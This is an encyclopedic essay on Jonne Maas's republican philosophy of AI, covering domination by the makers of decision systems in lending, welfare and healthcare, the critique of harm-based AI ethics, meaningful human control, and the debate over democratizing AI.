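# Jonne Maas on democratic legitimacy and public control of AI development

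## Jonne Maas's work and the republican idea of freedom

Jonne Maas is a philosopher of technology who studies the power that the makers of AI systems have over the people those systems affect. Maas argues that people are unfree when nobody effectively controls this power, even if it never harms them, and that AI development should therefore come under public control. The argument draws on republicanism, a political theory with roots in ancient Athens and Rome that is unrelated to the US Republican Party. The philosopher Philip Pettit and the historian Quentin Skinner revived it in the 1990s. Maas writes mostly about systems that make or support decisions about medical care, loans and welfare benefits, for example, rather than about chatbots or the most advanced general-purpose models.

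Maas majored in artificial intelligence as a bachelor's student at the University of Amsterdam, then studied philosophy of technology at the University of Twente, according to *Jonne Maas MSc*, a TU Delft staff profile from before the doctorate. At Delft, Jeroen van den Hoven, Catholijn Jonker and Juan Durán supervised the doctoral project, which Maas defended on 8 January 2025. Two research visits to the Australian National University gave Maas the chance to discuss the work with Pettit. The University of Amsterdam's *Featuring Jonne Maas* (2024), a notice for a talk that April, mentions a post as managing editor of the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*.

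Maas's dissertation, *Freedom in the Digital Age* (2025), collects six papers. Three appeared in journals in 2022. *Technology as Driver for Morally Motivated Conceptual Engineering*, which Maas wrote with Herman Veluwenkamp, Marianna Capasso and Lavinia Marin, argues that new technology can give people reason to revise a concept such as freedom. Maas wrote *Machine Learning and Power Relations* and *A Neo-Republican Critique of AI Ethics* alone. Van den Hoven co-wrote *Opening the Black Box of AI, Only to Be Disappointed*, and Aarón Moreno Inglés co-wrote *Beyond Participatory AI*. Maas took a three-page version of the final chapter to a conference on AI, ethics and society in October 2024. It appeared in the proceedings as *Making Sense of Digital Domination* (2025) two weeks after the defence. TU Delft's list of works by J.J.C. Maas also includes a paper outside the dissertation on voting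 advice applications, which are online tools that help people choose a party or candidate.

### Two conceptions of freedom

Isaiah Berlin distinguished negative freedom, the absence of interference by others, from positive freedom, mastery over oneself. Liberal thinkers mostly use the negative kind, which Maas calls freedom as non-interference. On this view, a person is free as long as nobody actually obstructs or coerces their choices. Natural limits do not count as interference, so being unable to jump ten metres into the air does not make anyone unfree.

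Republicans look instead at who is able to interfere. They define domination as being subject to another's power to interfere in one's choices when nobody effectively controls that power, whether or not its holder uses it. Freedom as non-domination is the view that a person is free only when nobody holds such power over them. Pettit compares a person's options to doors. Even if every door is open, a doorkeeper who can shut or hide one with impunity already has power over the person.

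The standard test case is a slave with a kind master, who never gives orders and lets the slave take part in ordinary social life. If freedom is strictly non-interference, the slave is free, since nobody obstructs the slave's choices. Republicans find this absurd because the slave's liberty lasts only as long as the master's goodwill, and nothing would stop the master from changing his mind tomorrow.

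The two views also disagree about whether interference always reduces freedom. A tax coerces people, so on the non-interference view it takes away some of their freedom. A republican can say that taxpayers remain free if the public controls the government that collects it. This control need not be constant. Maas compares it to riding a horse, where the rider can leave the reins alone while the horse goes the right way but has to be able to turn it when it does not.

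Much of the detail in Maas's account comes from the political theorist Frank Lovett, who sets three conditions for domination. The first is dependence, which Lovett measures by exit costs, or what a person thinks they would lose by leaving the relationship. The second is that one side has more power than the other to change what the other would otherwise prefer to do. The third is that this power is arbitrary, meaning that no effective rules, procedures or goals known to everyone involved constrain it. Maas illustrates the third condition with a museum guard. A guard who throws out a visitor for touching a painting acts under a rule that the visitor knows. If the guard throws people out on a whim and the manager ignores their complaints, the guard's power is arbitrary. All three conditions, and domination itself, are matters of degree.

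Seth Lazar, the philosopher who sponsored Maas's visits to Australia, also worries about the power of technology companies but does not accept this account. He prefers what he calls "probabilistic negative liberty", which takes into account how likely interference is as well as whether it happens. His reasons, given in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), are that eliminating every possibility of domination is neither possible nor desirable, and that the republican ideal combines several values that explain more when kept separate: liberty, equality in social relations, and collective self-determination.

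Lazar's alternative weakens the slave example, because most masters might well interfere, so most slaves are unfree on his view too. The two views disagree only about the slave whose master is practically certain to be kind. Maas still calls that slave unfree. Someone using Lazar's terms can answer that the slave's complaint is about inequality, and Maas comes close to conceding this in the 2022 critique, where the slave's deepest grievance is second-class status. The republican view still has in its favor the idea that people should not have to estimate the moods of the powerful to know how free they are.

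Maas uses the distinction against Shoshana Zuboff, whose work on "surveillance capitalism" describes how companies profit from collecting and analysing personal data. Zuboff holds that people lose freedom when a company such as Google captures their data and steers their behaviour. On her account, Google could do this because it developed in a lawless space, so the loss of freedom follows from uncontrolled power. Maas agrees that people have become less free but thinks they lost their freedom earlier, when companies acquired the unchecked power to do these things.

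The difference matters for policy because a company that stops collecting data gives people their freedom back only if the loss began with the collection. If it began with the company's power, they remain unfree until someone can hold the company to its decision. Maas also thinks that Zuboff's view is already partly republican. Zuboff defends a "right to the future tense", the ability to project oneself into a future of one's own making. Maas compares losing it to being a wife in a patriarchal society who needs her husband's permission to see friends, and so cannot make reliable plans even in the weeks when he gives it.

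### The critique of harm-based AI ethics

*A Neo-Republican Critique of AI Ethics* (2022) applies the same argument to the guidelines that governments, companies and research bodies had written for AI. Maas starts from a 2019 review in which Anna Jobin and colleagues examined 84 sets of guidelines and found that five principles appeared most often: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence, responsibility, and privacy. Maas reads all five as ways of preventing harm. For example, transparency helps people spot harm, and privacy protects them from data breaches. The European Commission's 2019 guidelines for trustworthy AI explicitly include "prevention of harm" as one of their four principles.

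Maas traces this pattern to John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which allows people to do as they wish unless they injure the rightful interests of others, and traces that principle to the idea of freedom as non-interference. An ethics built this way is mainly about what a system does to people, and much less about who decided to build it, who made the design choices, and whether the people affected could have objected. For example, a bank might remove all bias from its lending software but keep sole control over whether the software stays unbiased. The bank would satisfy harm-based guidelines, but a republican would ask who could stop it from reversing the change.

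The review of guidelines is weaker evidence for this than Maas suggests. Responsibility and transparency are tools for controlling power as well as preventing harm, since a person who gets an explanation of a decision can use it to challenge the decision. Some guidelines also name self-determination outright, and Maas acknowledges two examples, the Commission's principle of respect for human autonomy and a 2018 principle of democracy from the European Group on Ethics. The stronger evidence is that those with the power were largely left to police themselves. Companies adopted ethical guidelines voluntarily and faced no penalty for ignoring them, and the Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI law left most developers of high-risk systems to check their own work.

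Mill may be the wrong target. The 2022 paper acknowledges that he opposed slavery even under kind masters, but for a different reason than republicans do. Mill objects to the harm a master might do, while republicans object to the master's standing over the slave. In the dissertation, Maas goes further and says that scholars dispute how to interpret the harm principle, and that Nadia Urbinati has argued that it does cover relations of arbitrary power. Maas does not take up that debate, and explains only that they understand harm as interference with bad mental or physical consequences for the person who suffers it. If Urbinati is right, AI ethics inherited a narrow reading of Mill, and Maas is wrong to blame Mill himself. Maas's complaint about the guidelines would still hold, because it depends on what the guidelines ask of developers, regardless of where the idea came from.

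Maas also later narrowed the charge. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale divides work on the ethics of algorithms into two waves. The first tries to improve existing systems, and the second asks whether a system should exist and who should govern it. The charge applies mainly to the first wave. Writers in the second had been discussing power for some time, though Maas thinks they concentrated on the gap between marginalised groups and everyone else.

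### Facebook and Cambridge Analytica

The paper's main example is the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which broke in 2018. The political consulting firm used data from millions of Facebook users, most of whom were unaware of it, to build profiles of individual voters. Its software looked for undecided voters and sent them slanted advertisements, which favoured the Republicans in the 2016 US presidential election. Public anger centred on privacy and manipulation. Maas accepts both complaints and adds that the people targeted had no way to hold anyone to account.

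Part of the explanation is Facebook's near-monopoly. A social network is useful only if other people are on it, so one user who leaves loses a lot and puts little pressure on the company. Users also could not object to profiling they did not know about, and the automated system that chose what each of them saw made the operation harder to notice. Maas compares it with a campaign before the internet, when party workers went door to door. A resident could protest against a poster in the street or ask a canvasser to leave, but neighbours cannot contest an advertisement chosen for one person and shown on that person's screen. Maas places the domination mainly between Facebook and its users, because the users depended on Facebook. Cambridge Analytica went bankrupt after the scandal, while Facebook faced much milder consequences.

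Maas answers two objections. One is that there is no hard evidence that the targeting changed anyone's political preferences, so there may have been nothing to worry about. Maas replies that someone who fires a gun at another person and misses has still done wrong and should face the law. Maas adds that the firm should never have been in a position to target people at all.

The second half of that reply makes the republican argument, since a missed shot shows only that attempts can be wrong. But it faces a difficulty under Lovett's definition, on which one party has power over another if it can change what the other would otherwise prefer to do. If the advertisements influenced nobody because such advertisements cannot influence anybody, then the firm lacked that particular power, and the objection counts against the claim of domination as well as the claim of harm. Maas's case is safer if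 it rests on powers Facebook certainly had. It could let outsiders take its users' data and decide what those users saw, in both cases without asking them.

The other objection is that people who dislike Facebook can leave. Maas again replies that leaving is easy for some users but hard for those whose social life depends on the site. Maas then imagines a society in which sexual abuse of women goes unpunished and women stop leaving their houses. The women can avoid the danger by staying in, but nobody would say this makes them free, because they stay in out of fear and not because they want to. Maas thinks that a person who quits Facebook to escape secret profiling is in a similar position. The comparison is severe for a website, but it shows that leaving does not end domination when the only way to be safe is to give up what one wanted.

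### From platforms to systems nobody can avoid

By the time of the dissertation, Maas had conceded part of the second objection. Maas writes that people can avoid Google or Facebook and still function reasonably well in society, even if life becomes harder. This is one reason the dissertation moves away from online platforms, which most writing on digital domination still focuses on. For instance, James Muldoon and Paul Raekstad apply the idea of domination to gig workers under algorithmic management, and the more recent *Digital Domination* (2025) applies it to digital advertising and social media algorithms.

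Maas focuses on what they call core AI systems, which make or support decisions in sectors that people cannot avoid, such as healthcare, the courts and public benefits. Someone who distrusts the software in a benefits office cannot use a different office. The only way to avoid such systems is to move to another country, and fewer countries remain an option as the systems spread. Maas mainly has Europe and North America in mind. One example is a Dutch system for detecting fraud among childcare benefit applicants, which was criticized for indirect ethnic discrimination. Another is an American system for allocating healthcare that failed to give Black patients the care they needed because its designers had chosen a poor proxy for medical need.

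Maas also distinguishes the shapers of a system from the affected. The shapers are those who develop and deploy it, from programmers to chief executives and the organisations that use it. The affected are those subject to its output, directly or indirectly. Maas draws the line here, and not between marginalised groups and the rest of society, because on the republican view a person with a kind master is still unfree. A parent whose childcare claims have always gone through depends on the same software and officials as a parent the system wrongly flagged, and has no more say over either. A harm-based ethics would naturally start instead with the particular groups that the Dutch and American systems harmed.

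## How AI developers come to hold uncontrolled power

To show that AI systems dominate people, Maas has to show two things about those who make and run the systems: that they have power over the people affected, and that nobody effectively controls this power. Maas (2022), in *Machine learning and power relations*, gives an argument for both. The paper came out online in 2022 and in an issue of the journal *AI & Society* the next year. In outline, the argument goes like this:

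1. Shapers influence how an AI system behaves.
2. The system affects whether people reach their goals.
3. So these people depend on the shapers.
4. Such dependence gives the shapers power over them.
5. Nobody can effectively hold the shapers to account for how they use this power.
6. So there is a potential for domination.

The shapers of a system include its programmers and managers, the organisation that uses it, and the experts who advise them, such as doctors for a medical system. Together they pick the training data, set the acceptable error rate, choose between definitions of fairness, and decide whether to build the system at all. They do not intend every consequence, since old data can contain biases that nobody noticed, but Maas argues in the dissertation that putting the system into use is still a deliberate choice.

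The 2022 paper counts people as affected only if the system targets them directly, so it includes a man whose mortgage application fails but not his family. The dissertation includes the family too.

### From dependence to power

The argument that dependence creates power comes from the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi. Suppose agent X has a goal that a certain action would achieve, but X lacks the skill, resources or opportunity to take that action. If another agent, Y, can take it, then X depends on Y. Castelfranchi holds that Y therefore has power over X, because Y can choose whether to let X reach the goal.

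Maas applies this to a bank that uses machine learning to decide who gets a loan. The software compares each new application with earlier ones and gives the applicant a risk profile. Here the applicant is X, the loan is G, and A is approving the application. Applicants cannot approve their own loans but the bank can, so they depend on the bank. Because the bank uses the software to decide, applicants also depend on its designers.

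Power of this kind is very common; anyone with a burst pipe depends on a plumber in the same sense. Maas accepts that power over others is not wrong in itself, and objects only when the holder is unaccountable. The moral objection therefore depends mostly on the claim about accountability.

It is also unclear whether refusing a loan interferes with anyone, since the bank takes away nothing the applicant already had. In the last chapter of the dissertation, Maas lists four ways to interfere with a choice: removing an option, making it less attractive (with a penalty, for example), manipulating the person, and withholding the means to reach a goal when one could provide them. The fourth covers the bank, but it also covers everyone who declines to lend money to a stranger. Maas narrows it by saying that arbitrary interference matters mainly when it affects basic liberties, the choices a person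 needs to function in society as an equal. Refusing a home loan might affect a basic liberty, but refusing a holiday loan probably would not.

### Degrees of domination

Maas varies the loan example in three ways to show that domination comes in degrees, one of which is the number of banks. If there is only one bank, applicants depend on it more because they have nowhere else to go. If there are several, each has less power over them, provided that the banks decide differently. Maas mentions that credit-scoring systems often use open-source software written by people outside the bank. If all the banks in a country relied on the same scoring model, someone rejected by one would be rejected by all of them, and having five banks would be little better than having one. People applying to a public benefits office have no alternative either, so they depend on it as they would on a single bank.

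The borrower's need matters too. A loan refusal affects someone who has to support a family or buy a house much more than someone who wants some spare money in their account.

Finally, the bank might make one person responsible for everything the system produces. Maas says this would provide at least some legal accountability. It helps applicants more if that person can overturn a refusal, because applicants then have some control over the decision. They have much less if the person only takes the blame afterwards, although the prospect of blame may make the bank more careful.

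Because so much depends on circumstances, Maas claims only that machine learning creates a "potential for domination". The phrase is odd, because domination already concerns what someone could do. If a bank has no rivals and no appeals process, and could reject a desperate applicant on a whim, it already dominates that applicant. The phrase makes more sense if it means that machine learning makes domination possible and the setting determines how much of it results.

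Maas then says that any potential for domination is a problem. This is an overstatement, since a bank with ten independent rivals and a good appeals process may have too little uncontrolled power to worry about. In the dissertation, Maas concedes that the paper left the link between domination and core AI systems "relatively underdeveloped".

### Power spread over many people

Maas argues that the shapers of an AI system, taken together, have power over everyone the system affects. Maas also considers the objection that so many people contribute to a system that the influence of each may seem too small to count as power. A programmer who cleans the data for a credit model, for example, does not control anyone's mortgage. Maas agrees that it would be a mistake to single out one person, but the claim is about the shapers as a group.

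This reply works well for a bank, whose managers can order a change, but less well for a loose collection of contributors. The volunteers who wrote an open-source library, the firm that sold the data and the bank that bought it have no common plan and no way of making decisions together. The outcome depends on all of them, but domination requires an agent who could interfere with an applicant at will, and their combined influence does not show that they form one. Maas's argument is therefore safest when applied to organisations that can decide whether and how to use a system, which in the loan example means the bank and perhaps the company that supplied the software.

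The number of contributors can also make things worse for the applicant, because each of them can blame the others.

### What machine learning adds

Loan applicants depended on banks long before banks had computers, and a loan officer could turn someone down because of their accent. Maas thinks machine learning makes the bank's power harder to hold to account, for two reasons.

The designers of a system that learns from data do not fully determine what it does. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that this creates a "responsibility gap", in which a system causes harm and nobody can fairly be blamed. Many of these systems are also opaque. Even the developers cannot always explain why a system produced a certain output, so it is hard to tell whether there were good grounds for it or whose choices led to it.

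Suppose the bank has turned down most past applicants from one postal code. The system may learn to reject new applicants from there, and so judge them on their neighbours' records. If the bank then uses these refusals as training data, the pattern grows stronger. Nobody at the bank chose to penalise the neighbourhood, and an applicant who sees only the refusal does not know what to complain about. Maas does not think judging people by statistics is always wrong. A republican could accept it if the applicant had an effective way to hold the bank to account.

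Developers sometimes catch such faults. Google found that its software had classified people as gorillas, and Amazon stopped using a recruitment tool that was biased against women. But opacity makes faults harder to find, and a person who suspects one may be unable to prove it. Maas points out in the dissertation that the harm often shows up only in statistics. A study might show that a system refuses too many people from one group, while no member of the group can prove whether they personally faced discrimination or just got an inaccurate result.

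Maas does not compare any of this with the loan officer. Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, whose work *Digital Domination* discusses, argue that algorithms could reduce domination because they have no will of their own, leave officials less discretion, and make decisions that do not vary with hunger, pride or mood. For this to happen, they say, citizens must have equal influence over the bank's officials, so that customers can challenge decisions and the algorithm does not just transmit its creators' will.

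The point about wills does not trouble Maas, who thinks that the shapers hold the power through the software. The point about discretion is more serious, but automation moves discretion as well as reducing it. The loan officer has less, while whoever sets the cut-off score now decides for every applicant. This is a good reason to worry about automated lending, but it applies equally to a simple scoring formula that anyone can read, so some of what Maas attributes to machine learning may come from automation in general.

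Maas also moves quickly from responsibility to accountability. Even if nobody deserves blame for the postal code pattern, the law could make the bank explain the refusal, reconsider it and pay compensation, just as a manufacturer can be liable for a faulty product when no employee did anything wrong. A gap in moral responsibility therefore does not have to leave the bank's power uncontrolled, and getting the decision reversed matters more to an applicant than whether anyone deserves blame for it. Maas does distinguish responsibility from accountability and calls legal liability a first step in the right direction, but thinks a fair system should combine it with moral accountability.

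### Why transparency is not enough

If opacity is part of the problem, better tools for understanding AI systems should help. The 2022 paper leaves room for this by calling the opacity "current". Researchers have since become better at understanding how neural networks work internally, and each advance weakens this part of the argument. If a bank could find the postal code rule, it could remove it, and a regulator could demand an explanation if it didn't. Banks can also use simpler models that people can read in full, so the opacity of a lending system is partly the bank's choice.

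Maas is more pessimistic in the dissertation, which distinguishes technical transparency (how a system works inside) from process transparency (how an organisation developed or bought it). Maas cites work by Juan Durán and Nico Formanek to suggest that full technical transparency may be impossible, because explaining one element always leaves others to explain. But an explanation doesn't need to be that complete. Human decisions never come with a complete explanation either, and people still manage to appeal against them. The applicant needs to know that the postal code counted against them, not what every number in the model does.

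Maas has a better argument that would hold even for a perfectly transparent system. A dictator who was completely open about how he intended to rule would still be a dictator, because his subjects could not influence or contest what he did. Similarly, if a bank published its model, its training data and the minutes of the meetings where it chose them, applicants would still have no power over what it did next, and the bank could stop publishing whenever it liked.

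Better tools might even widen the gap between the two sides, since the people with access to the model benefit from them first. If the bank learns more about how its system sorts applicants and tells them nothing, it gains an advantage over them.

Maas still regards transparency as necessary, along with public involvement and regulation, because people need information to judge whether someone is acting in their interests. But people who know how a system works may be able to game it, and disclosure can reveal sensitive information.

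A formal right to object is also not enough. Maas and Van den Hoven discuss a satire by Os Keyes and colleagues about software that picks out lonely old people and turns them into food. The satirists improve the system by making it fair, transparent and accountable, and for accountability they give each person ten seconds to object.

### Meaningful human control

Another way to address responsibility gaps is to rethink what it means to control a machine. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven did this in 2018 with an account of "meaningful human control", a phrase that comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Veluwenkamp, Capasso, Maas and Marin discuss the account as one of three case studies in their 2022 paper on conceptual engineering. Maas contributed the part of the paper on freedom.

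Conceptual engineering means working out which version of a concept people ought to use, rather than describing the one they already use. The paper uses John Rawls's distinction between a concept, such as justice, and its various conceptions, such as justice as fairness. It examines what purpose a concept has to serve in a given setting and which conception serves it best. New technology can create settings in which the usual conception serves that purpose badly.

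The concept of control is meant to help settle who is responsible. Engineers usually say that people control a machine as long as they can physically intervene. On this view, someone in the driver's seat of a car with adaptive cruise control is in control, and so potentially responsible for whatever goes wrong, even if they do not know enough to intervene properly. By the same standard, nobody controls a fully autonomous car, so nobody is responsible for what it does. The authors think both verdicts conflict with our moral judgements.

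Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven replace the ability to intervene with two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant human reasons for acting. "The system" here includes the people and organisations around the machine.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and appreciates their own responsibility for its behaviour.

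A car that slows near a school because children might run into the road is responding to a relevant reason, even though nobody touches the brake. A driver who could grab the wheel but doesn't know when to lacks meaningful control.

Critics object that this is no longer a theory of control. The 2022 paper replies that people need a conception of control over autonomous systems that fits their judgements about responsibility, and that this one fits best. The paper does not recommend this conception for every case. For instance, it would not help decide whether people control the movements of their own bodies.

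The other case studies work in a similar way. The authors argue that critical thinking depends on a person's surroundings as well as their skills, because social media can make it very hard for even a skilled thinker to think critically. On freedom, they cite Francis Fukuyama and colleagues, who compare the power of large technology companies to a loaded gun on a table. Nobody is firing it at the moment, but it may not be safe to leave it there. On the republican conception of freedom, the companies' power already makes people less free, even if it is not being used against them.

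Kuilman (2025) argues in *AI that Glitters is not Gold*, another Delft dissertation, that both conditions for meaningful human control are hard to meet. Tracking is hard because designers cannot know in advance everything that will be relevant. Correcting their mistakes later is also difficult, since policies and habits form around a technology once it spreads, as they did around cars.

Tracing tends to rely on who caused an outcome and who knew what, but these facts do not settle whether a designer should answer for something the technology encouraged, but did not force, a user to do. Kuilman concludes that tracing also needs explicit norms about who ought to be responsible, and suggests making systems contestable throughout their lifetimes so that people with other ideas about what is relevant can get them changed.

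### Control without freedom

The 2022 paper treats control and freedom as separate cases, and does not ask whether a system could be under meaningful human control and still dominate people. The loan example suggests that it could. Suppose the bank's system responds to all the right reasons, such as income, existing debts and the law against discrimination, and ignores postal codes. If a senior manager also understands its limits and accepts responsibility for what it does, the bank meets both conditions for meaningful human control. But if applicants cannot appeal, have no say in which reasons count, and cannot stop the bank from replacing the system without asking anyone, they are no freer than people with a kind master.

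The two theories use the word "track" differently. Maas, following Pettit, holds that power is not arbitrary if the people subject to it ultimately force its holder to track their interests. Meaningful human control requires the system to track the relevant reasons, but it does not require that anyone outside the bank be able to make it do so. The person who satisfies the tracing condition may also be a bank employee who answers only to the bank.

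A defender could reply that the relevant reasons include those of the applicants. The 2022 paper partly supports this. It describes meaningful human control as giving people a fair opportunity to have their deepest values and interests reflected in how technology behaves, and adds that nobody should be in a position to control them by selling them an illusion of control. This is close to the republican ideal, but the two conditions do not guarantee it. A system could reflect the applicants' values only because a conscientious designer guessed them correctly, and the next designer might not try to.

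Kuilman's proposal to make systems contestable would bring the two ideas closer together if the bank had to act on a successful challenge. The tracing condition would then also be more useful to applicants. It ensures that someone understands the system well enough to deal with a complaint, but does not require that person to consider one.

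## Democratic legitimacy and the dispute over democratizing AI

Loan applicants are free only if someone controls the bank's power over them. Whether the applicants themselves must share in that control depends on what makes power arbitrary, and Maas has used two accounts of this.

### From controlled power to democracy

The 2022 critique uses Lovett's procedural view, on which power is not arbitrary if effective and publicly known rules constrain it. Suppose a financial regulator publishes rules for automated lending, inspects every bank's software and fines banks that break the rules. The banks can no longer refuse people on a whim, and applicants know what to expect. The banks' power could then meet the procedural standard even if applicants and the public had no say over the regulator.

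By the last chapter of the dissertation, Maas has moved to a view from Pettit, on which power is non-arbitrary only if something forces its holder to track the best interests of the people subject to it. Maas adds that these people must somehow control the power themselves, which requires some form of democracy; control by a third party is not enough. They can exercise this control by taking part in decisions or by contesting them. They need transparency, and they also need regulation so that their involvement does not depend on the goodwill of the powerful.

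The two views can lead to different conclusions about the same bank. Suppose the regulator's published rules required banks to reject every applicant from a certain postal code. On the procedural view, a bank that followed this rule would not dominate anyone, although the rule might be unjust for other reasons. On the interest-tracking view, the applicants would be unfree, because nothing forced the bank or the regulator to consider their interests.

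Still, Maas doesn't adequately explain why protecting people's interests requires democracy. A third party can force someone to act in another person's interests, as courts do when they supervise a child's guardian. Maas needs a further reason why borrowers must share in the control. One possible reason is that people should help decide what their interests are. Maas weakens this reason by equating best interests with the basic liberties and taking these as given, since a court could protect a fixed list of liberties without consulting anyone. But Maas also accepts that the list varies between cultures, which gives the reason some support because someone has to decide what the list includes.

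The case of the kind master gives a better reason. If a regulator protects borrowers only because its current head cares about them, the borrowers have exchanged dependence on the bank for dependence on the regulator. Adding a second regulator to watch the first would only make them depend on the second. The problem ends when the people at the bottom have some control over whoever is at the top. That control can be indirect. Voters who can replace the government that appoints the regulator have some control over the regulator, even if no borrower ever sits on a committee about lending software.

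Maas was already suggesting public control of AI development in 2022, so the conclusion came before the definition that best supports it.

### Where a system gets its authority

Maas and Van den Hoven approach legitimacy differently, by asking what reason anyone has to act on an AI system's output. In their example, two sheets of paper list the same train times, but British Rail issued only one of them. A traveller has reason to rely on the official sheet, and to use it when telling others about the trains, because of the institution behind it. The philosopher John Searle calls the rights and duties that come with such official status "deontic powers". A twenty-dollar bill has them because people accept it as money, regardless of the words on it.

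Maas and Van den Hoven call the record of where a system got its status its deontic provenance. A system that advises judges may be accurate, fair and transparent even if nobody with the right to approve it for use in court has done so. They accept that high accuracy can be a reason to act on the system's output, but this is separate from whether the system was properly approved. For example, a stranger who could perfectly predict which defendants will reoffend would still have no authority to sentence them.

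They also borrow a principle from metaphysics that whatever is inherited must have a source. If A inherits a status φ, it does so from some source Δ, and nothing in Δ inherited φ from anything else. Jonathan Schaffer gives the example that nobody can be rich just by having an endless line of debtors, each borrowing from the one before. Similarly, a hospital might use a diagnostic system because its purchasing department approved it, under powers from the board, which acts under a health law, but this chain has to end in something with authority of its own.

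Maas and Van den Hoven leave for later work what would make a system's provenance well-founded and whether existing systems meet that standard. The EU's AI Act could be a good enough source, though they note that critics think industry had too much influence over it. A system can have several sources, such as national and European law, and a source need not be a law. They suggest that leaders who were never formally selected, such as Martin Luther King or Greta Thunberg, can also provide one.

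This is a large gap, because a dictator's system for choosing whom to arrest could also have perfect paperwork leading back to the dictator. Maas values provenance partly because citizens who can trace a system know whom to challenge, but they still don't know whether that person deserves to be obeyed. The interest-tracking view could fill the gap. On that view, a source is good enough if the people subject to it can force it to track their interests. Informal leaders don't fit this view well, because their followers can desert them but nobody else has much control over them.

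Lazar separates two questions about anyone who governs: whether they use their power legitimately, and whether they are the right people to have it. Maas and Moreno Inglés ask both about the shapers of AI systems, whose power resembles a government's when their software decides, for instance, who receives benefits. Lovett's rules mostly concern how the shapers use their power, while deontic provenance concerns whether they should have it. A company might run a benefits system impeccably even though no public body decided that a company should run it.

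### What "democratizing AI" means

In the technology industry, democratizing AI usually means making AI easy to get and use. *Democratizing AI from a Sociotechnical Perspective* (Noorman and Swierstra, 2023) reports that Cassie Kozyrkov, then Google's chief decision scientist, compared it to building an affordable microwave. In *Democratising AI*, Seger and colleagues (2023) distinguish four meanings of the phrase: wider use of AI, wider participation in developing it, wider sharing of the profits, and democratic governance. They argue that the first three are not good in themselves. A public that governed AI democratically might decide to restrict access to some systems.

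Maas is concerned with governance, where "democratic" is still ambiguous. Maas and Van den Hoven illustrate this with a small card computer that David Chaum designed in the 1980s to let people bank and shop under digital pseudonyms. Chaum expected the card to protect privacy, and thereby freedom and democracy. The political theorist Langdon Winner objected that Chaum had not explained what kind of democracy he wanted. Pseudonyms for shoppers do little for democracy if it means that citizens take part in decisions directly, but they do more if it is mainly about protecting civil liberties.

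Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, write that it is still unsettled what democratizing AI means and whether it is desirable. They defend the idea against eight sceptical arguments that they consider initially plausible but mistaken.

### Himmelreich's objections

The best-known sceptic is the political philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. His *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022) opposes calls for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. He argues that these calls have weak grounds, and that the participation they propose would duplicate existing institutions, use resources in ways that create injustice, cause moral oversights of its own, and be the wrong response to the injustices that motivate it.

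The charge of weak grounds depends on when people are entitled to demand democratic legitimacy. As Noorman and Swierstra explain Himmelreich's view, people can ask why they should accept an arrangement if it coerces them, has a pervasive impact on their lives, or involves them in a scheme of social cooperation. States do all three, but Himmelreich argues that AI by itself does none of them. In his view, software in a court is coercive only because courts are, its wider impact comes from the social structures around it, and it neither creates nor extends schemes of cooperation.

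Participation also takes time and money and can lead to worse-informed decisions. In *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) quote his point that the most marginalised people often lack the time, money, connections and freedom to organise. Inviting everyone to take part could therefore give more influence to people who already have a lot of it.

Himmelreich still wants AI to be democratic, but he would achieve this by making the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. Maas and Moreno Inglés describe his approach as deliberative, meaning that it relies on public reasoning more than on the number of participants. Democratic institutions would settle coarse-grained matters, such as performance standards, while experts, developers and entrepreneurs would settle fine-grained ones, such as what data to train a model on.

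### Does AI coerce people?

Maas and Moreno Inglés accept much of Himmelreich's argument. They agree that participation takes a lot of resources and that involving everyone is neither desirable nor feasible, and they would include representatives of the affected groups instead. They reject his claims about coercion and pervasive impact.

They use "coercion" in a wider sense. A state coerces people by making them pay taxes, and they argue that AI does so by making people subject to it, because medicine, finance and the courts now rely on it and nobody can opt out and still function in a modern society. A single application may create no new coercion, but the systems together do. They draw on Richard Sclove, who argued in 1995 that technologies work like social structures and affect even people who do not use them.

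This sense of coercion also applies to electricity, sewers and a shared clock, since nobody can live normally in a modern city without them. Sclove might welcome this, since he wanted democratic control of technology in general. Many countries do put water and power under some public control. But the argument then gives no special reason to democratize AI. It also covers the ordinary database software in a benefits office, which few people would want to vote on. And if AI is like the electricity grid, perhaps it needs a regulator and ordinary legislation, as the grid has, which is close to Himmelreich's own position.

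Maas and Moreno Inglés may not need the wider sense of coercion. They report that Himmelreich accepts that AI is coercive in sectors that are already coercive, such as public administration and the courts. Many of Maas's core systems are in these sectors. A tax office that uses software to decide which families must repay their childcare benefits coerces people in the ordinary sense. For systems like this, the dispute is about whether existing institutions already provide enough democratic control. The wider sense matters more for private banks and hospitals, but even there the republican argument could do without it, because uncontrolled power over someone's basic liberties is objectionable in itself.

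They reply, on pervasive impact, that nobody can separate software from its social setting. For example, developers choose a definition of fairness and the system carries that choice into society, so the impact is not due to society alone. This is true, but paper forms also carry their designers' choices into society. A stronger reply would show that the software greatly increases the impact. Wielinga and Buijsman do this for social networks and search engines, which could not come close to their present reach without algorithms. The comparable claim about a benefits office would be that software lets it screen every family in the country, which its caseworkers could never do by hand.

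Maas and Moreno Inglés do not answer the point about social cooperation, and they do not have to if any one of the conditions is enough, as Wielinga and Buijsman take it to be. An example from Noorman and Swierstra could still answer it. In a renewable energy community, neighbours produce and share solar power, and software may determine whose electric car charges first. The neighbours are clearly cooperating, and the software helps set the terms of their cooperation.

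### Who should make the technical decisions

Noorman and Swierstra agree with Himmelreich that the need for legitimacy comes from the whole arrangement of people, institutions and technology, not just the software. But they reject his division between coarse-grained and fine-grained decisions. An elected body might decide that a neighbourhood should share its electricity fairly, and a company might then make much of the political decision by turning this into a problem of finding the best price. Even whether to include a remote off-switch in a smart meter is a political choice, because the switch makes it easier to sell prepaid electricity but could let hackers cut off whole neighbourhoods.

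These examples show that some technical decisions are political. Many others are not, and a parliament could not review every technical decision. Himmelreich could keep his division but leave to experts only the technical questions whose answers make little difference to who gets what.

Noorman and Swierstra also criticise the advocates of democratization. They say the more radical proposals would bring democracy into the companies that design and build AI, and cite as an example a 2022 text by Maas and Juan Durán, which is not one of the dissertation's six papers. They prefer such proposals to leaving everything to existing institutions, but find that the proposals tend to rely on ideas of democracy that are too restricted and rigid.

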